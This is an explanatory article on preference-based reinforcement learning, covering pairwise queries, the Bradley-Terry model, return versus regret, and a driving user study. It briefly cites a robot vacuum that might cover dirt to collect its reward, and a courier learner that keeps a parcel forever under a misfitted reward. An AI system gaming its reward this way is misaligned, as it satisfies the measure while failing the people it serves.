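# Pairwise choices and replays as low-effort human feedback in policy search

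## Why ask a supervisor to choose rather than to show or to score

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains a computer system, the learner, from the choices that a person, the supervisor, makes between pairs of options. The supervisor picks the better option in each pair instead of writing a formula for good behaviour or performing the task. The options may be two actions the learner could take in one situation, or replays of two stretches of its earlier behaviour. The learner derives a rule for acting from these choices, and the rule also has to work in situations that no question covered. Researchers have applied these methods to simulated robots, video games and driving, and the methods are now a standard part of training the language models behind chatbots.

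### The basic concepts

A car has caught up with a slow truck on a two-lane road. It can overtake, or slow down and stay behind. The *state* is whatever the decision depends on, here the two speeds, the gap between the vehicles and the oncoming traffic. Overtaking and slowing down are the *actions*. Each action leads to a new state, partly by chance, since other drivers react in ways the car cannot control. A *policy* is the rule the learner uses to pick an action in each state. It may be probabilistic, so in a given state the car might overtake nine times out of ten. Running a policy produces a *trajectory*, the sequence of states and actions $s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots$ from catching up with the truck to, for example, reaching the next town. A short recorded piece of a trajectory is a *clip*.

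Standard reinforcement learning adds a *reward*, a number $r(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$. The sum of the rewards along a trajectory is the *return*, usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards:

$$r(s_0,a_0) + \gamma\, r(s_1,a_1) + \gamma^2 r(s_2,a_2) + \dots$$

The *Q-value* $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the return expected from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the policy $\pi$.

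Suppose the car's designer gives 2 points for getting past the truck, takes off 1 point for every ten seconds behind it and 1,000 points for a collision, and does not discount later points. If the road widens after thirty seconds, slowing down and passing then is worth −3 + 2 = −1. If overtaking now ends in a collision one time in a thousand, it is worth 0.999 × 2 − 0.001 × 1,000, or about 1, so the car should overtake. If the designer raises the collision penalty to 5,000 and the road and traffic stay the same, overtaking is worth about −3, and the car should stay behind the truck.

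*Policy search* means looking for a good policy by trying candidates and improving on them. Some writers use the term only for methods that adjust the policy's parameters directly. In a broader sense, it also includes methods that use Q-values or a learned reward.

### What a supervisor can supply

A designer knows that a collision is far worse than a delay, but has no good reason to set the penalty for a collision at 1,000 rather than 5,000, and the number determines what the car does. *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues) gives a starker example from medicine, where researchers had assigned a reward of −60 to the death of a patient. A learner can also collect a reward without doing the task. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded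 when its camera detects no dirt, and may therefore cover the dirt up.

*Programming by Feedback* (Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2014) ranks learning systems by how much expertise they require from the supervisor. From most to least, the supervisor assigns a reward to every state, demonstrates the task, corrects the learner's own attempt, or ranks two attempts.

A supervisor who demonstrates a task does not have to assign numerical scores. The learner either copies the demonstration, such as a person driving a car, or infers a reward that would explain it (inverse reinforcement learning). But the supervisor must be able to do the task, and a robot arm with many joints is hard to steer by hand. Even competent demonstrations can mislead. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey et al., 2020) cites evidence that people want an autonomous car to drive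 more timidly than they do, so a car that faithfully copied their overtaking would be too bold for them.

A supervisor gives a correction by altering a trajectory that the car has produced, for instance by starting the overtaking manoeuvre two seconds later. This takes less effort than a whole demonstration, but the supervisor still has to know what a better drive would look like. Akrour and colleagues explain that in one such method, by Jain and colleagues (2013), the person takes over the exploration, and the learner is less likely to get stuck on a policy that is better only than similar policies.

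To choose, a supervisor only needs to recognise the better of two performances. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) was written with swarms of robots in mind. Because the desired behaviour belongs to the swarm as a whole, an expert can hardly say what reward a single robot should get or show it what to do, but can often still tell which of two performances was better. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) compares people who guide a learner in this way to a sports coach, whose comments help athletes who are better at the sport than the coach.

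A supervisor can also score the car's driving, by pressing one button for good and another for bad or by giving marks on a scale. Like choosing, this requires only judgement, and Zhang and colleagues report a case in which learners trained on such feedback ended up with better policies than their trainers. But it is hard to decide what the signal means. Suppose the supervisor presses "good" as the car pulls out. Some methods treat the press as the reward for that moment. The TAMER algorithm treats it as roughly the Q-value of the action under the policy the supervisor has in mind. COACH treats it as a measure of how much better the action was than what the car usually does in that state, which fits trainers who stop praising an action once the learner performs it regularly. With simulated feedback, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) showed that whether these algorithms converge depends on whether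 the feedback has the meaning they assume. Silence is also ambiguous, because trainers may withhold a signal when they approve or when they disapprove, depending on their instructions.

A comparison has no zero point or scale, so a strict supervisor and a lenient one give the same answer if they rank the two drives the same way. But a comparison doesn't record how much better one drive is, so a slightly smoother lane change and an avoided crash both count only as "better". Wirth and colleagues observe that scores can be converted into comparisons but not the reverse. They grant that a ranking derived from scores holds more information than a single choice, and leave open whether people can provide the extra information reliably.

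### One bit at a time

In all these forms of feedback, the supervisor picks something from a set, and the set differs between forms. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) takes this description from earlier work. For example, a demonstrator picks one trajectory from all the possible ones, while someone comparing trajectories picks one from two.

The number of possible answers limits how much information an answer can convey. If a stretch of road involves twenty successive decisions between overtaking and slowing down, a demonstration singles out one of $2^{20}$ sequences, about a million, and can carry up to 20 bits. A choice between two replays of that stretch can carry at most 1 bit, a limit that Bıyık and colleagues weigh against the ease of answering. *Dueling RL* (Pacchiano, Saha and Lee, 2021) makes this limit part of the problem definition, in which the learner receives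 only a 0 or a 1 for each pair of trajectories. The answer yields a full bit only if the learner had assigned equal probability to both options. If it had already given one of them a probability of 90%, the expected yield is 0.47 bits.

The ceiling applies to each answer, not to what comparisons can reveal in total. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) shows that when rewards are weighted sums of known features, comparisons across all pairs of trajectories leave less doubt about the weights than demonstrations or corrections do. A demonstration shows only that the supervisor's drive is at least as good as the alternatives from the same starting state, and a correction is also tied to one starting state. A comparison can set any drive against any other, such as overtaking on a clear road against overtaking in fog. This advantage is not yet practical,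 since it requires an enormous number of answers and pairs with different starting states. In such pairs the supervisor may have preferred the road rather than the driving, and Wirth and colleagues knew of no algorithm in 2017 that could handle them.

Because each answer gives so little information, the learner has to do more itself. In *APRIL* the learner runs a policy, the supervisor ranks the resulting trajectory against the best one so far, and the learner revises its estimate of what the supervisor values and searches for the next policy to show. The learner therefore has to generate all the behaviour, including the bad attempts, and generalise from a handful of rankings to trajectories that nobody has ranked. Akrour and colleagues pair their ordering of human expertise with one of machine autonomy, which runs from a learner that computes the best policy for a written reward to one that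 depends on rankings and also chooses what to show according to how much the answer would help it find a better solution. Asking for rankings works well where trial runs are easy to do and expertise is scarce. It suits a car in a simulator better than a car on a public road, where every poor candidate policy is a hazard.

### Comparing actions, states or trajectories

Wirth and colleagues distinguish preferences by what the supervisor compares. An action preference ranks two actions in the same state, such as overtaking over slowing down. A state preference ranks two situations, such as being in an open lane over being boxed in behind the truck. A trajectory preference ranks two whole courses of events, or two clips from them. A question about two actions in one state is an *action query*, and a question about two recorded trajectories or clips is a *trajectory query*.

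Action preferences make the learner's job simple. If it knows the best long-term action in every state, it has its policy and only needs to generalise to other states. The supervisor's job is harder, because whether to overtake now depends on what happens over the next minute and how the car will drive during it. An answer that reflects only the next moment is of little use, since the learner cannot weigh a momentary advantage in one state against a momentary drawback in another. Fürnkranz and colleagues avoid the need for foresight by running a given policy after each candidate action and comparing the outcomes. They also note that chess commentators use separate symbols for moves and positions. The only move that averts immediate defeat may deserve the highest mark and still leave the player in a bad position, so judgements of an action and of the state it leads to are not interchangeable.

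State preferences connect distant parts of the state space and are slightly easier to give, although the supervisor must still estimate what will follow from each state. To act on these preferences, the learner needs a model of which actions lead to which states.

A supervisor comparing trajectories can see the outcomes instead of predicting them, so Wirth and colleagues call trajectory preferences the least demanding kind and the most widely used. But the learner's task becomes harder, because it must work out which part of a trajectory led to the choice. If the supervisor prefers one two-minute drive to another, the cause may be the overtaking, the braking before it or the distance kept afterwards. This is the temporal credit assignment problem. Formally, trajectory preferences include the other kinds, since a preference between two actions is a preference between two trajectories one step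 long.

Both kinds of query date from the start of the field. In 2011 Cheng and colleagues published an early version of Fürnkranz and colleagues' method, which ranks actions, and Akrour and colleagues published a method that ranks trajectories. A year later *APRIL* added a way of selecting what to show, and learned a competent policy from a couple of dozen rankings on each of two simulated problems, driving an underpowered car up a hill and planning a cancer treatment. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues introduced a deep neural network as the reward model, a function that learns to score behaviour in agreement with the supervisor's choices. Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray (2024), in *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, credit this step with making the approach usable for harder robotic tasks and Atari games. Work on summarising text and following instructions came next,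 and the release of ChatGPT made the technique widely known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. In that setting the prompt is the state and the response is the action. The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that many methods treat each prompt as independent of the others. A response is then a trajectory one action long, so the two kinds of query are the same. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes human feedback as now one component of a longer training process, which also includes reinforcement learning on tasks with verifiable answers.

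### Fewer questions or easier questions

A method can reduce the supervisor's burden by asking fewer questions or by making each question easier, but improving one may worsen the other. In Christiano and colleagues' work, the number of human answers could be as low as 1% of the number of actions the learner took. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a drastic reduction in effort, but caution that watching two trajectories and choosing between them may take more time and thought than labelling a single action.

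Reducing the number of questions can make them harder to answer. Bıyık and colleagues imagine a car that has to learn how fast its owner wants it to merge, somewhere between 20 and 30 mph, with every speed equally likely at the outset. The quickest way to narrow a range is to halve it, so a naive learner asks whether the owner would rather merge at 24.9 or 25.1 mph. A perfect judge's answer would provide a full bit of information, but a human owner cannot feel the difference and has to guess, so the learner gains no information.

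The conflict is avoidable in this case. If the owner prefers whichever speed is closer to their ideal, a choice between 22 and 28 mph also splits the range at 25, and most people could answer it at once. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) found, in simulations and with human users, that a learner asks easier questions and learns faster when it selects them with the person's uncertainty in mind. But once the learner has narrowed the range to between 24 and 26 mph, a wide pair no longer helps much, because 22 and 28 are similarly far from an ideal of, say, 24.6.

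The length of a replay raises the same conflict. Akrour and colleagues concede that the long trajectories in *APRIL* increase the chance of a wrong ranking. Short ones, which Wilson and colleagues used in 2012, are less work to watch, but someone must know which starting situations are worth showing. Few comparisons are easy at the start of training, when all the learner's attempts may look equally hopeless, or near the end, when two good attempts differ so little that people often misjudge them. In both phases the supervisor gets little back for the effort and may begin to answer inconsistently, which makes the learner's next attempts worse.

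## How one choice is turned into evidence about what the supervisor wants

A supervisor who picks overtaking over staying behind the truck has probably picked the option they value more. To learn from the choice, the learner needs a formula for how likely the supervisor was to make it under each reward they might have in mind. Most methods use the Bradley-Terry model.

### The response model

Suppose each option has a positive weight, and the supervisor picks an option with a probability equal to its share of the total weight. The weight should rise with the option's value $v$. Adding the same amount to both values should change nothing, because a comparison has no zero point. Only an exponential weight, $e^{\beta v}$, meets both conditions, so the chance of choosing the first option is

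$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{\beta v_1}}{e^{\beta v_1} + e^{\beta v_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta z}}, \qquad z = v_1 - v_2.$$

Here $z$ is the first option's advantage in value and $\beta$ is the supervisor's reliability. If $\beta$ is 0, the supervisor picks either option with equal probability. As $\beta$ grows, the supervisor picks the better option more consistently, and errors are most common when the options are close in value. Researchers call such a supervisor *Boltzmann-rational*, after a similar formula in physics. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compare the model to chess ratings, where the difference between two players' Elo points gives the chance that one beats the other. Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Learning with Trees*, write the model with a temperature, which they also call β but which is $1/\beta$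 in the notation here.

Other curves are possible. In *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019) require only that the chance never falls as $z$ rises and that swapping the options swaps the probabilities. The curve for a supervisor who never errs meets both conditions, as does a straight line, which they use in their proofs. Real errors also follow patterns that depend on more than $z$.

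### Updating on an answer

Suppose the learner does not know how bad the supervisor considers a collision. Under hypothesis A, the penalty is 2,000 points, and under hypothesis B it is 5,000. Overtaking still earns 2 points and ends in a collision one time in a thousand, so it is worth about 0 under A and −3 under B. Staying behind is worth −1 under both. The advantage of overtaking is 1 under A and −2 under B. With $\beta = 1$, the supervisor would choose to overtake with probability 0.731 if A is true and 0.119 if B is true.

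The supervisor chooses to overtake. If the learner started from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(A \mid \text{overtake}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.731}{0.5 \times 0.731 + 0.5 \times 0.119} \approx 0.86.$$

The answer multiplied the odds on A by 0.731/0.119, or about 6. A second, independent choice of the same kind multiplies them by 6 again and raises the probability of A to 0.97. If the supervisor's first choice had been to stay behind, the probability of A would have dropped to 0.23. Independence matters because a supervisor who misjudged the gap once will probably misjudge it again a minute later, and the learner would then count one mistake as two pieces of evidence.

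The strength of the evidence also depends on $\beta$. The first answer would have raised the probability of A to only 0.54 if $\beta$ were 0.1, but to 0.997 if it were 3, so a learner that overestimates its supervisor's reliability becomes too confident too soon. The choices cannot fully determine $\beta$, because doubling every reward and halving $\beta$ leaves all the probabilities the same.

The update works the same way for whole trajectories, except that there is an unknown reward for each combination of state and action instead of a single unknown penalty. Novoseller and colleagues describe each trajectory by how many times it visits each combination. Only the differences between the two trajectories' counts affect the choice, so if both drives contain the same braking, the supervisor's choice gives no information about braking.

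### How many answers it takes

Suppose the learner has 20 candidate policies and wants to find the one the supervisor has in mind. Four answers can form only $2^4 = 16$ patterns, so the learner could not tell at least two of the policies apart. Five answers can form 32 patterns, but they are enough only if they are error-free and each question splits the remaining candidates roughly in half. A knockout contest, which eliminates one policy per answer, would take 19 answers.

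To do better than a knockout, the learner needs some structure connecting the policies, so that an answer about one pair also rules out others. *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (2011) shows that a related problem, ranking $n$ objects in a space of $d$ dimensions, takes at least on the order of $2d \log_2 n$ comparisons. Binary search achieves the minimum in one dimension, where the objects lie in a line, but in two or more dimensions some arrangements may require at least $n-1$ comparisons.

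Errors in the answers increase the number needed. The overtaking question yields 0.3 bits on average when $\beta = 1$ and the learner starts from even odds. At that rate, it would take about fifteen answers to tell 20 policies apart. Bits measure only how much an answer reduces the learner's uncertainty, but the value of information depends on whether the answer leads to better behaviour.

### Fitting a reward model

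A learner can update a short list of hypotheses one by one, but a neural network with many thousands of adjustable weights can represent far too many rewards to list. Christiano and colleagues instead search for a single reward that fits the answers. Their network takes what the learner observed and did at one step of a clip and produces a number, the predicted reward. The sum of these numbers over a clip serves as its value $v$ in the Bradley-Terry formula, with $\beta$ set to 1. Training then minimises the *log-loss*:

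$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{\text{answers}} \ln P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected}).$$

A confident wrong prediction incurs a large loss. When the supervisor chooses to overtake, hypothesis A incurs a loss of 0.31 and B a loss of 2.13, while a 50/50 prediction would incur 0.69. The reward hypothesis with the lowest total loss makes the recorded answers most probable. It would also rank first under Bayes' rule if all the hypotheses had started out equally probable.

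For each answer, training raises the predicted value of the chosen option and lowers that of the rejected one, by an amount proportional to $1 - P$. That factor is 0.27 for a model that agrees with A and 0.88 for one that agrees with B, so an answer changes the model less if the model already predicted it. Although nobody labels single steps, the network can learn to score them because similar steps recur in many clips. If the supervisor keeps choosing clips without tailgating over clips with it, tailgating ends up with a low reward.

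Christiano and colleagues count a tie as half a choice for each clip and discard pairs that the supervisor cannot compare. They assume that people answer at random 10% of the time, so the predicted chance of a choice never goes above 95%. They also train several networks on different random samples of the answers and average the results. Disagreement between the networks gives a rough indication of which other rewards would fit the answers almost as well, which a single best fit cannot provide.

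The reward model can be a decision tree instead of a neural network. Bewley and colleagues fitted trees with about 20 end points, few enough for a person to read, and found them broadly competitive with neural networks on simulated aircraft manoeuvres. The response model has hardly changed. In *SENIOR*, Ni, Lu and colleagues (2025) still train robot arms with the same sum of rewards and the same loss.

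When the clips have equal length, this fit leaves part of the reward undetermined. Adding a constant to the reward of every step changes both sums equally, so the predictions stay the same, but the best policy may change. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a task with a reward of −1 per step until the learner reaches a goal. Adding 2 makes the reward +1 per step, and the best policy is then to avoid the goal forever. The problem disappears if every run lasts the same number of steps, as it does in many experiments.

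### Return, regret or Q-value

The Bradley-Terry formula requires a value for each option but does not define it. The usual value for a clip is its return, counted only from its first frame to its last. Knox and colleagues question this with two clips of a car near a brick wall. In one, the car speeds towards the wall, and the clip ends just before the crash. In the other, the car escapes a crash and scrapes the wall. The first clip has the higher return because it leaves out the crash, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

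They propose that people compare *regret*, the amount by which the behaviour falls short of the best available. Let $V^*(s)$ be the highest return that any policy can expect from state $s$, and $Q^*(s,a)$ the Q-value of action $a$ there if the learner acts in the best way afterwards. The regret of a clip is

$$\text{regret} = \sum_t \left[ V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t) \right].$$

If each step has a reward of −1, a clip of two steps towards a goal and a clip of two steps away from it both have a return of −2. The first clip has zero regret. Each step away has a regret of 2, one point for the step and one for undoing it, so the second clip has a regret of 4.

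For an action query, the natural value to compare is the Q-value. *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (2023), which includes a user study on driving, has two comparison methods that offer people the two actions with the highest Q-values. Comparing the actions by regret gives the same result, because both start from the same state, so $V^*$ cancels and leaves only the difference between their Q-values. Return and regret also agree on complete trajectories that start in the same state, if chance doesn't affect the outcome. They can differ on short clips or when chance does affect the outcome.

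Suppose a supervisor who never makes errors compares returns. This supervisor prefers a clean overtake to waiting, and waiting to a collision, whether the collision penalty is 2,000 or 5,000, so no number of answers would reveal whether overtaking is worth the risk. Knox and colleagues prove this for a similar gamble. If the supervisor does make errors, their frequency gives some indication of how large the differences in return are. If the supervisor compares regret instead, the answers concern the decision rather than its outcome, and Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited answers would always determine the best policy. But comparing regret requires much more of the supervisor, who has to know what the best behaviour would have been.

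### Testing return against regret

To find out which account fits people better, Knox and colleagues recruited participants online and taught them a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. A van paid 1 or 2 dollars per move, depending on the road surface, gained 50 for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep. Coins and roadblocks changed the total slightly. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing people who misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 answers from 50 participants.

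Since they knew the true rewards, they could calculate how well each account predicted the answers. The average log-loss was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for return and 0.57 for regret. Neither account is far below guessing, partly because every tie adds a loss of at least 0.69 under both. A second analysis supports regret more directly. Among pairs with the same difference in return, participants still tended to prefer the clip that improved the van's prospects.

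The researchers then fitted a reward to the answers under each assumption. With roughly 20 to 90 answers, the regret model produced near-optimal driving more often than the return model. With 180 or more, both models always did, although the regret model usually did slightly better. The design did not favour the regret model, since the grid made the best route hard to work out from most positions and the researchers had collected some of the pairs solely to help the return model. Without those pairs, the return model did worse than driving at random. But the study used a single game with known rewards and no element of chance, so the researchers could not tell whether people judge the quality of the decisions or the expected outcome.

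*Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes a user study with five volunteers, most of whom sometimes preferred the clip with the lower return, even though the interface displayed the returns. Clips with a high return could look clumsy or indirect. A study this small is weak evidence, and the result may mean only that the benchmark's reward differs from what people want.

### What the supervisor expects from the learner

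Under the regret model, the supervisor compares behaviour with the best possible behaviour. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* that people instead judge by what they believe the learner can do. In their example, a short road runs along a cliff edge and a longer one runs inland. A supervisor who expects flawless driving prefers the cliff road, and a learner that drives imperfectly may then go over the edge. In their human study, priming participants to hold different beliefs about the learner's abilities significantly changed their choices. In theory, the supervisor should assume that the learner will follow the best policy that training on the available pairs could produce, which is usually worse than perfect.

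*SP3O* (2026) reports that most work still assumes choices reflect return. It proposes a middle position, modeling choices with the Q-values of the policy under evaluation, so the supervisor needs to understand only where that policy leads.

A different response is to change how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested this in the delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. Participants who saw each clip's return or regret on screen chose more in line with that number, although nobody had told them to use it. Training people to calculate one or the other also shifted their choices within the game. In a new game about a spaceship, training in return still had an effect, but training in regret did not. The researchers suspect fatigue, because regret is harder to calculate. Rewording the question helped only in some settings. These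 results suggest that people have no single fixed way of comparing clips, so the learner's designers should decide what they want compared and ask for it. The distinction between return and regret matters less for most chatbot training, where each option is a single response.

### When the learner assumes the wrong thing

A wrong assumption can turn sensible answers into a harmful reward. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) construct a three-state example in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, which can be pictured as a courier's job. While waiting, the courier earns nothing and has a 1 in 15 chance of getting an order at each step. The courier loses 1 point for each step spent holding the parcel, earns 20 for delivering it, and then goes back to waiting. The best policy is to deliver every parcel at once, which earns 19 points every 17 steps on average.

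The supervisor compares single steps from the same state and, sensibly, takes into account what will follow. Holding a parcel is then worth 16.8 points more than waiting, and a delivery 18.9 more. The learner assumes that the answers reflect only the rewards within the clip. With enough answers, it fits a reward equal to these values, up to a constant:

| State | True reward | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|
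| Waiting | 0 | 0 |
| Holding the parcel | −1 | 16.8 |
| Delivering | 20 | 18.9 |

Under the fitted reward, a courier who keeps the parcel forever collects 16.8 points per step, while one who delivers averages 2.1. The learner therefore keeps the parcel and loses a point per step under the true reward, which is the worst possible result. One remedy is to include the supervisor's expectations in the response model. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) does this by adding the return the supervisor expects after the clip to the return within it. It shows that the learner can then infer the supervisor's goals even if the supervisor's beliefs about the future are wrong.

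The standard assumption nevertheless often works in practice, and *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation. If people choose by regret, a learner that assumes they choose by return ends up fitting the *advantage* of each action, which is its regret with the sign reversed. The best action in every state has an advantage of 0, and all others are negative. For the courier, delivering the parcel would score 0 and holding on to it about −2.1, so a learner that treated these numbers as rewards would still deliver. But if an estimation error puts an action's score slightly above 0, the learner may loop to collect that score repeatedly. The paper recommends taking the action with the highest estimated advantage in each state, which avoids the loop and makes a separate round of reinforcement learning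 unnecessary.

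## Choosing between two actions in the same state

An action query shows the supervisor one state and two actions, such as *overtake* and *slow down*, and leaves them to judge what would follow from each. Their choice depends on who they expect to drive afterwards. A supervisor who imagines their own driving may choose to overtake, while one who has watched the learner may choose to slow down. Both can be right, because the Q-value of an action depends on the policy that follows it. Any method that learns from action queries therefore has to assume which policy the supervisor had in mind.

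### Ranking actions by simulation

Fürnkranz and colleagues use a simulator to compare two actions in a state, assuming that the learner follows its current policy after taking either one. The learner starts with a random policy and a sample of states. The simulator tries every action several times in each state. If the runs after one action are better than the runs after another by a statistically significant margin, the learner records a preference for the first action over the second in that state. It then trains one classifier per pair of actions to predict the preferred action from a description of the state. In a new state, every classifier votes, and the learner takes the action with the most votes. This rule becomes the policy for the next round of simulations.

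The learner ends up with a ranking of the actions in each state, but no numerical values for them. An earlier method by Lagoudakis and Parr (2003) ran the same simulations but recorded only the best action, and only if it significantly beat all the others. If overtaking and slowing down come out equal and tailgating is clearly worse than both, the earlier method discards the state, while the ranking method keeps two preferences.

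The difference matters more when there are many actions, because a single clear winner is rare. Fürnkranz and colleagues tested both methods on balancing a pole and on driving an underpowered car out of a valley, with 3, 5, 9 and 17 levels of force. The earlier method's highest success rate fell as the number of actions grew, while the ranking method's stayed about the same. A hybrid that trained the ranker only on pairs involving the best action also declined, so the improvement came from the additional comparisons. Comparing two random actions per state also worked, but less efficiently, because simulating five actions in one state can produce ten preferences, while simulating two produces at most one.

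These tests used numerical rewards to make the comparison with the earlier method fair, but a test on simulated cancer treatment used none. The learner chose one of four doses each month for six months. A treatment the patient survived counted as better than one in which the patient died. If the patient survived both, one treatment counted as better only if its worst toxicity and final tumour size were both no greater than the other's. Otherwise the two were incomparable, and the learner recorded no preference. On 200 new simulated patients, the learned policy had a lower death rate than random dosing or any constant dose.

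All of these comparisons came from a formula, so the experiments show that a learner can build a policy from action preferences but do not test whether people can supply them. The method also needs a simulator that can restart from any chosen state.

### Asking during the drive

A car on the road cannot go back and try both actions. It has to decide while driving whether to consult the supervisor. In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023) do most of the learning in advance, so that an answer can change the car's behaviour immediately.

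Before the drive, the learner trains on many driving tasks. Each task $\omega$ represents a kind of driver, with its own preferred lane, speed range, acceleration and following distance. In the driving experiments, a deep neural network learned the Q-values for each of 100 tasks. The resulting library $Q(s,a;\omega)$ gives the value of any action for any of these kinds of driver.

During the drive, the learner does not know which task its supervisor has in mind, so it keeps a probability for each one, starting from equal probabilities. At each step it goes through these stages:

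1. It lists the possible pairs of actions. The car can shift left, shift right, speed up, slow down or do nothing, which makes ten pairs.
2. For each pair and each possible answer, it calculates how the answer would change the task probabilities, using Bayes' rule and the Bradley-Terry model.
3. It calculates how much better it could expect to do after hearing the answer than without it. This is the value of information.
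4. If the most valuable question is worth more than a threshold $c$, it asks that question and updates its probabilities.
5. It takes the action with the highest Q-value averaged over the tasks.

The learner does not retrain during the drive, since an answer changes only the weight of each task. When the action is continuous, such as the motion of a robot arm, the learner cannot list every pair, so it examines a random sample.

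The paper illustrates the method with a car that is behind a slower vehicle and cannot move further left. An aggressive driver might move right and overtake, while a calmer one would probably slow down. Because the driver's style is unknown, the car prompts the driver to choose between the two actions.

### What an answer is worth

Suppose the library contains only two drivers, one bold and one cautious, and the learner initially gives each a probability of 50%. The bold driver values overtaking at 10 and slowing down at 4, while the cautious driver values them at 2 and 8. Each driver chooses the action they value more 90% of the time, so an answer of "overtake" raises the probability that the driver is bold to 90%, and "slow down" lowers it to 10%.

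| Action | Bold driver | Cautious driver | Average before asking | Average after "overtake" | Average after "slow down" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtake | 10 | 2 | 6 | 9.2 | 2.8 |
| Slow down | 4 | 8 | 6 | 4.4 | 7.6 |

Without asking, the best the car can expect is 6. After an answer of "overtake" it would overtake and expect 9.2, and after "slow down" it would slow down and expect 7.6. The two answers are equally likely, so the average is 8.4 and the question is worth 8.4 − 6 = 2.4. Perfect answers would make it worth 3, and random ones would make it worth nothing. In general,

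$$\text{value} = \sum_{\text{answers}} P(\text{answer})\, \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[Q(s,a;\omega) \mid \text{answer}\big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[Q(s,a;\omega)\big].$$

The value of a question depends on whether the answer could change what the car does. Suppose both possible drivers would want to overtake now, but one likes to keep a longer distance from the car ahead. A question about distance might provide a full bit of information about which driver it is, but it would have no value now because the car will overtake whatever the answer is.

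The learner can use the same reasoning to decide when to stop asking. After one answer of "overtake", the bold driver has a probability of 90%. If the car asked again and the answer was "slow down", the two answers would cancel out, and overtaking would be no worse than slowing down. Neither answer would make slowing down the better choice, so repeating the question has zero value.

A question can never have a negative value in this calculation, since the learner could always ignore the answer. Without a threshold, the learner would ask whenever the answer had any chance of helping. The threshold $c$ represents the burden of interrupting the supervisor, in the same units as the reward. The researchers tried values until the learner asked roughly as many questions as they wanted, and settled on 0.05 for driving.

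The formula printed in *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* mistakenly takes the maximum inside the average over tasks, so it averages the value of the best action for each driver. In the example, this gives 9 before the question, 9.8 after "overtake" and 8.2 after "slow down". The last two average 9, so the question appears to have no value. This happens with every question because, by the law of total expectation, the average of the updated expectations equals the original expectation for any quantity that depends only on the task. A learner that used the printed formula would therefore never ask anything. The maximum has to go outside the average because the car must take the same action whichever driver it has. The paper also describes the criterion in words as the expected improvement in the Q-value of the action taken, which fits the corrected version. The learner in the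 experiments did ask questions, so its software presumably used that version too.

The corrected formula still makes two simplifying assumptions. The first, built into the library's Q-values, is that the car will drive perfectly for its actual supervisor from the next step on, which is too optimistic if the car still won't know who that is. The second is that the car will never ask another question, which is too pessimistic. The paper argues that the two errors can offset each other. Suppose the car is still some distance from the truck and both drivers want it to keep going straight. The library's value for going straight is 9, the average of 10 and 8. If the car never asked, it could expect only 6 when it reached the truck, but if it asked there, it could expect 8.4, which is close to 9. The researchers found that the approximation worked well in their experiments and left a theoretical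 analysis for later.

### A study with 22 people

In simulation, the method scored higher than two simpler rules with fewer questions. One rule queries the supervisor at random moments. The other, which adapts a novelty test from earlier work, does so when the Q-value of the best action varies a lot between the tasks that are still plausible. Simulated supervisors answered the questions in these driving tests, with preferences from 487 tasks outside the learner's library. The method can therefore work for a driver it has not trained for, at least if that driver resembles some in the library.

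The researchers then recruited 22 people for an online version. Participants stated their preferred lane and speed, and which mattered more to them. The researchers told them to answer consistently. Each participant supervised five drives with each method, in random order and without knowing which method was which. Afterwards they rated the methods on seven-point scales.

| Average result | Value of information | Novelty rule | Random timing |
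|---|---|---|---|
| Questions asked | 8.24 | 10.33 | 8.81 |
| Same question asked at consecutive steps | 0.00 | 8.51 | 1.03 |
| Deviation from preferred speed (%) | 7.94 | 14.7 | 11.3 |
| Share of time in preferred lane | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Rating: asked at important decision points | 5.32 | 4.00 | 4.23 |
| Rating: offered reasonable options | 4.95 | 4.82 | 3.41 |
| Rating: drove the way I wanted | 5.36 | 4.73 | 4.32 |

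The clearest difference is that most of the novelty rule's questions repeated the previous one. The rule triggers a question when an action's value is uncertain, and this uncertainty can remain high after the supervisor has settled which action to take. In a grid maze, the novelty rule did worse than random timing. The researchers suggest that it asked questions where the answer didn't matter and that, because the rule is fixed, it could get stuck in a state where a question was needed but would never be triggered.

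The total number of questions is less informative because the researchers had tuned all three methods in simulation to ask about equally often. With a similar number of answers, the car's average speed was much closer to what people wanted, but the difference in lane keeping was well within the margin of error. The researchers measured speed only for participants who cared more about speed, and lane keeping only for the rest.

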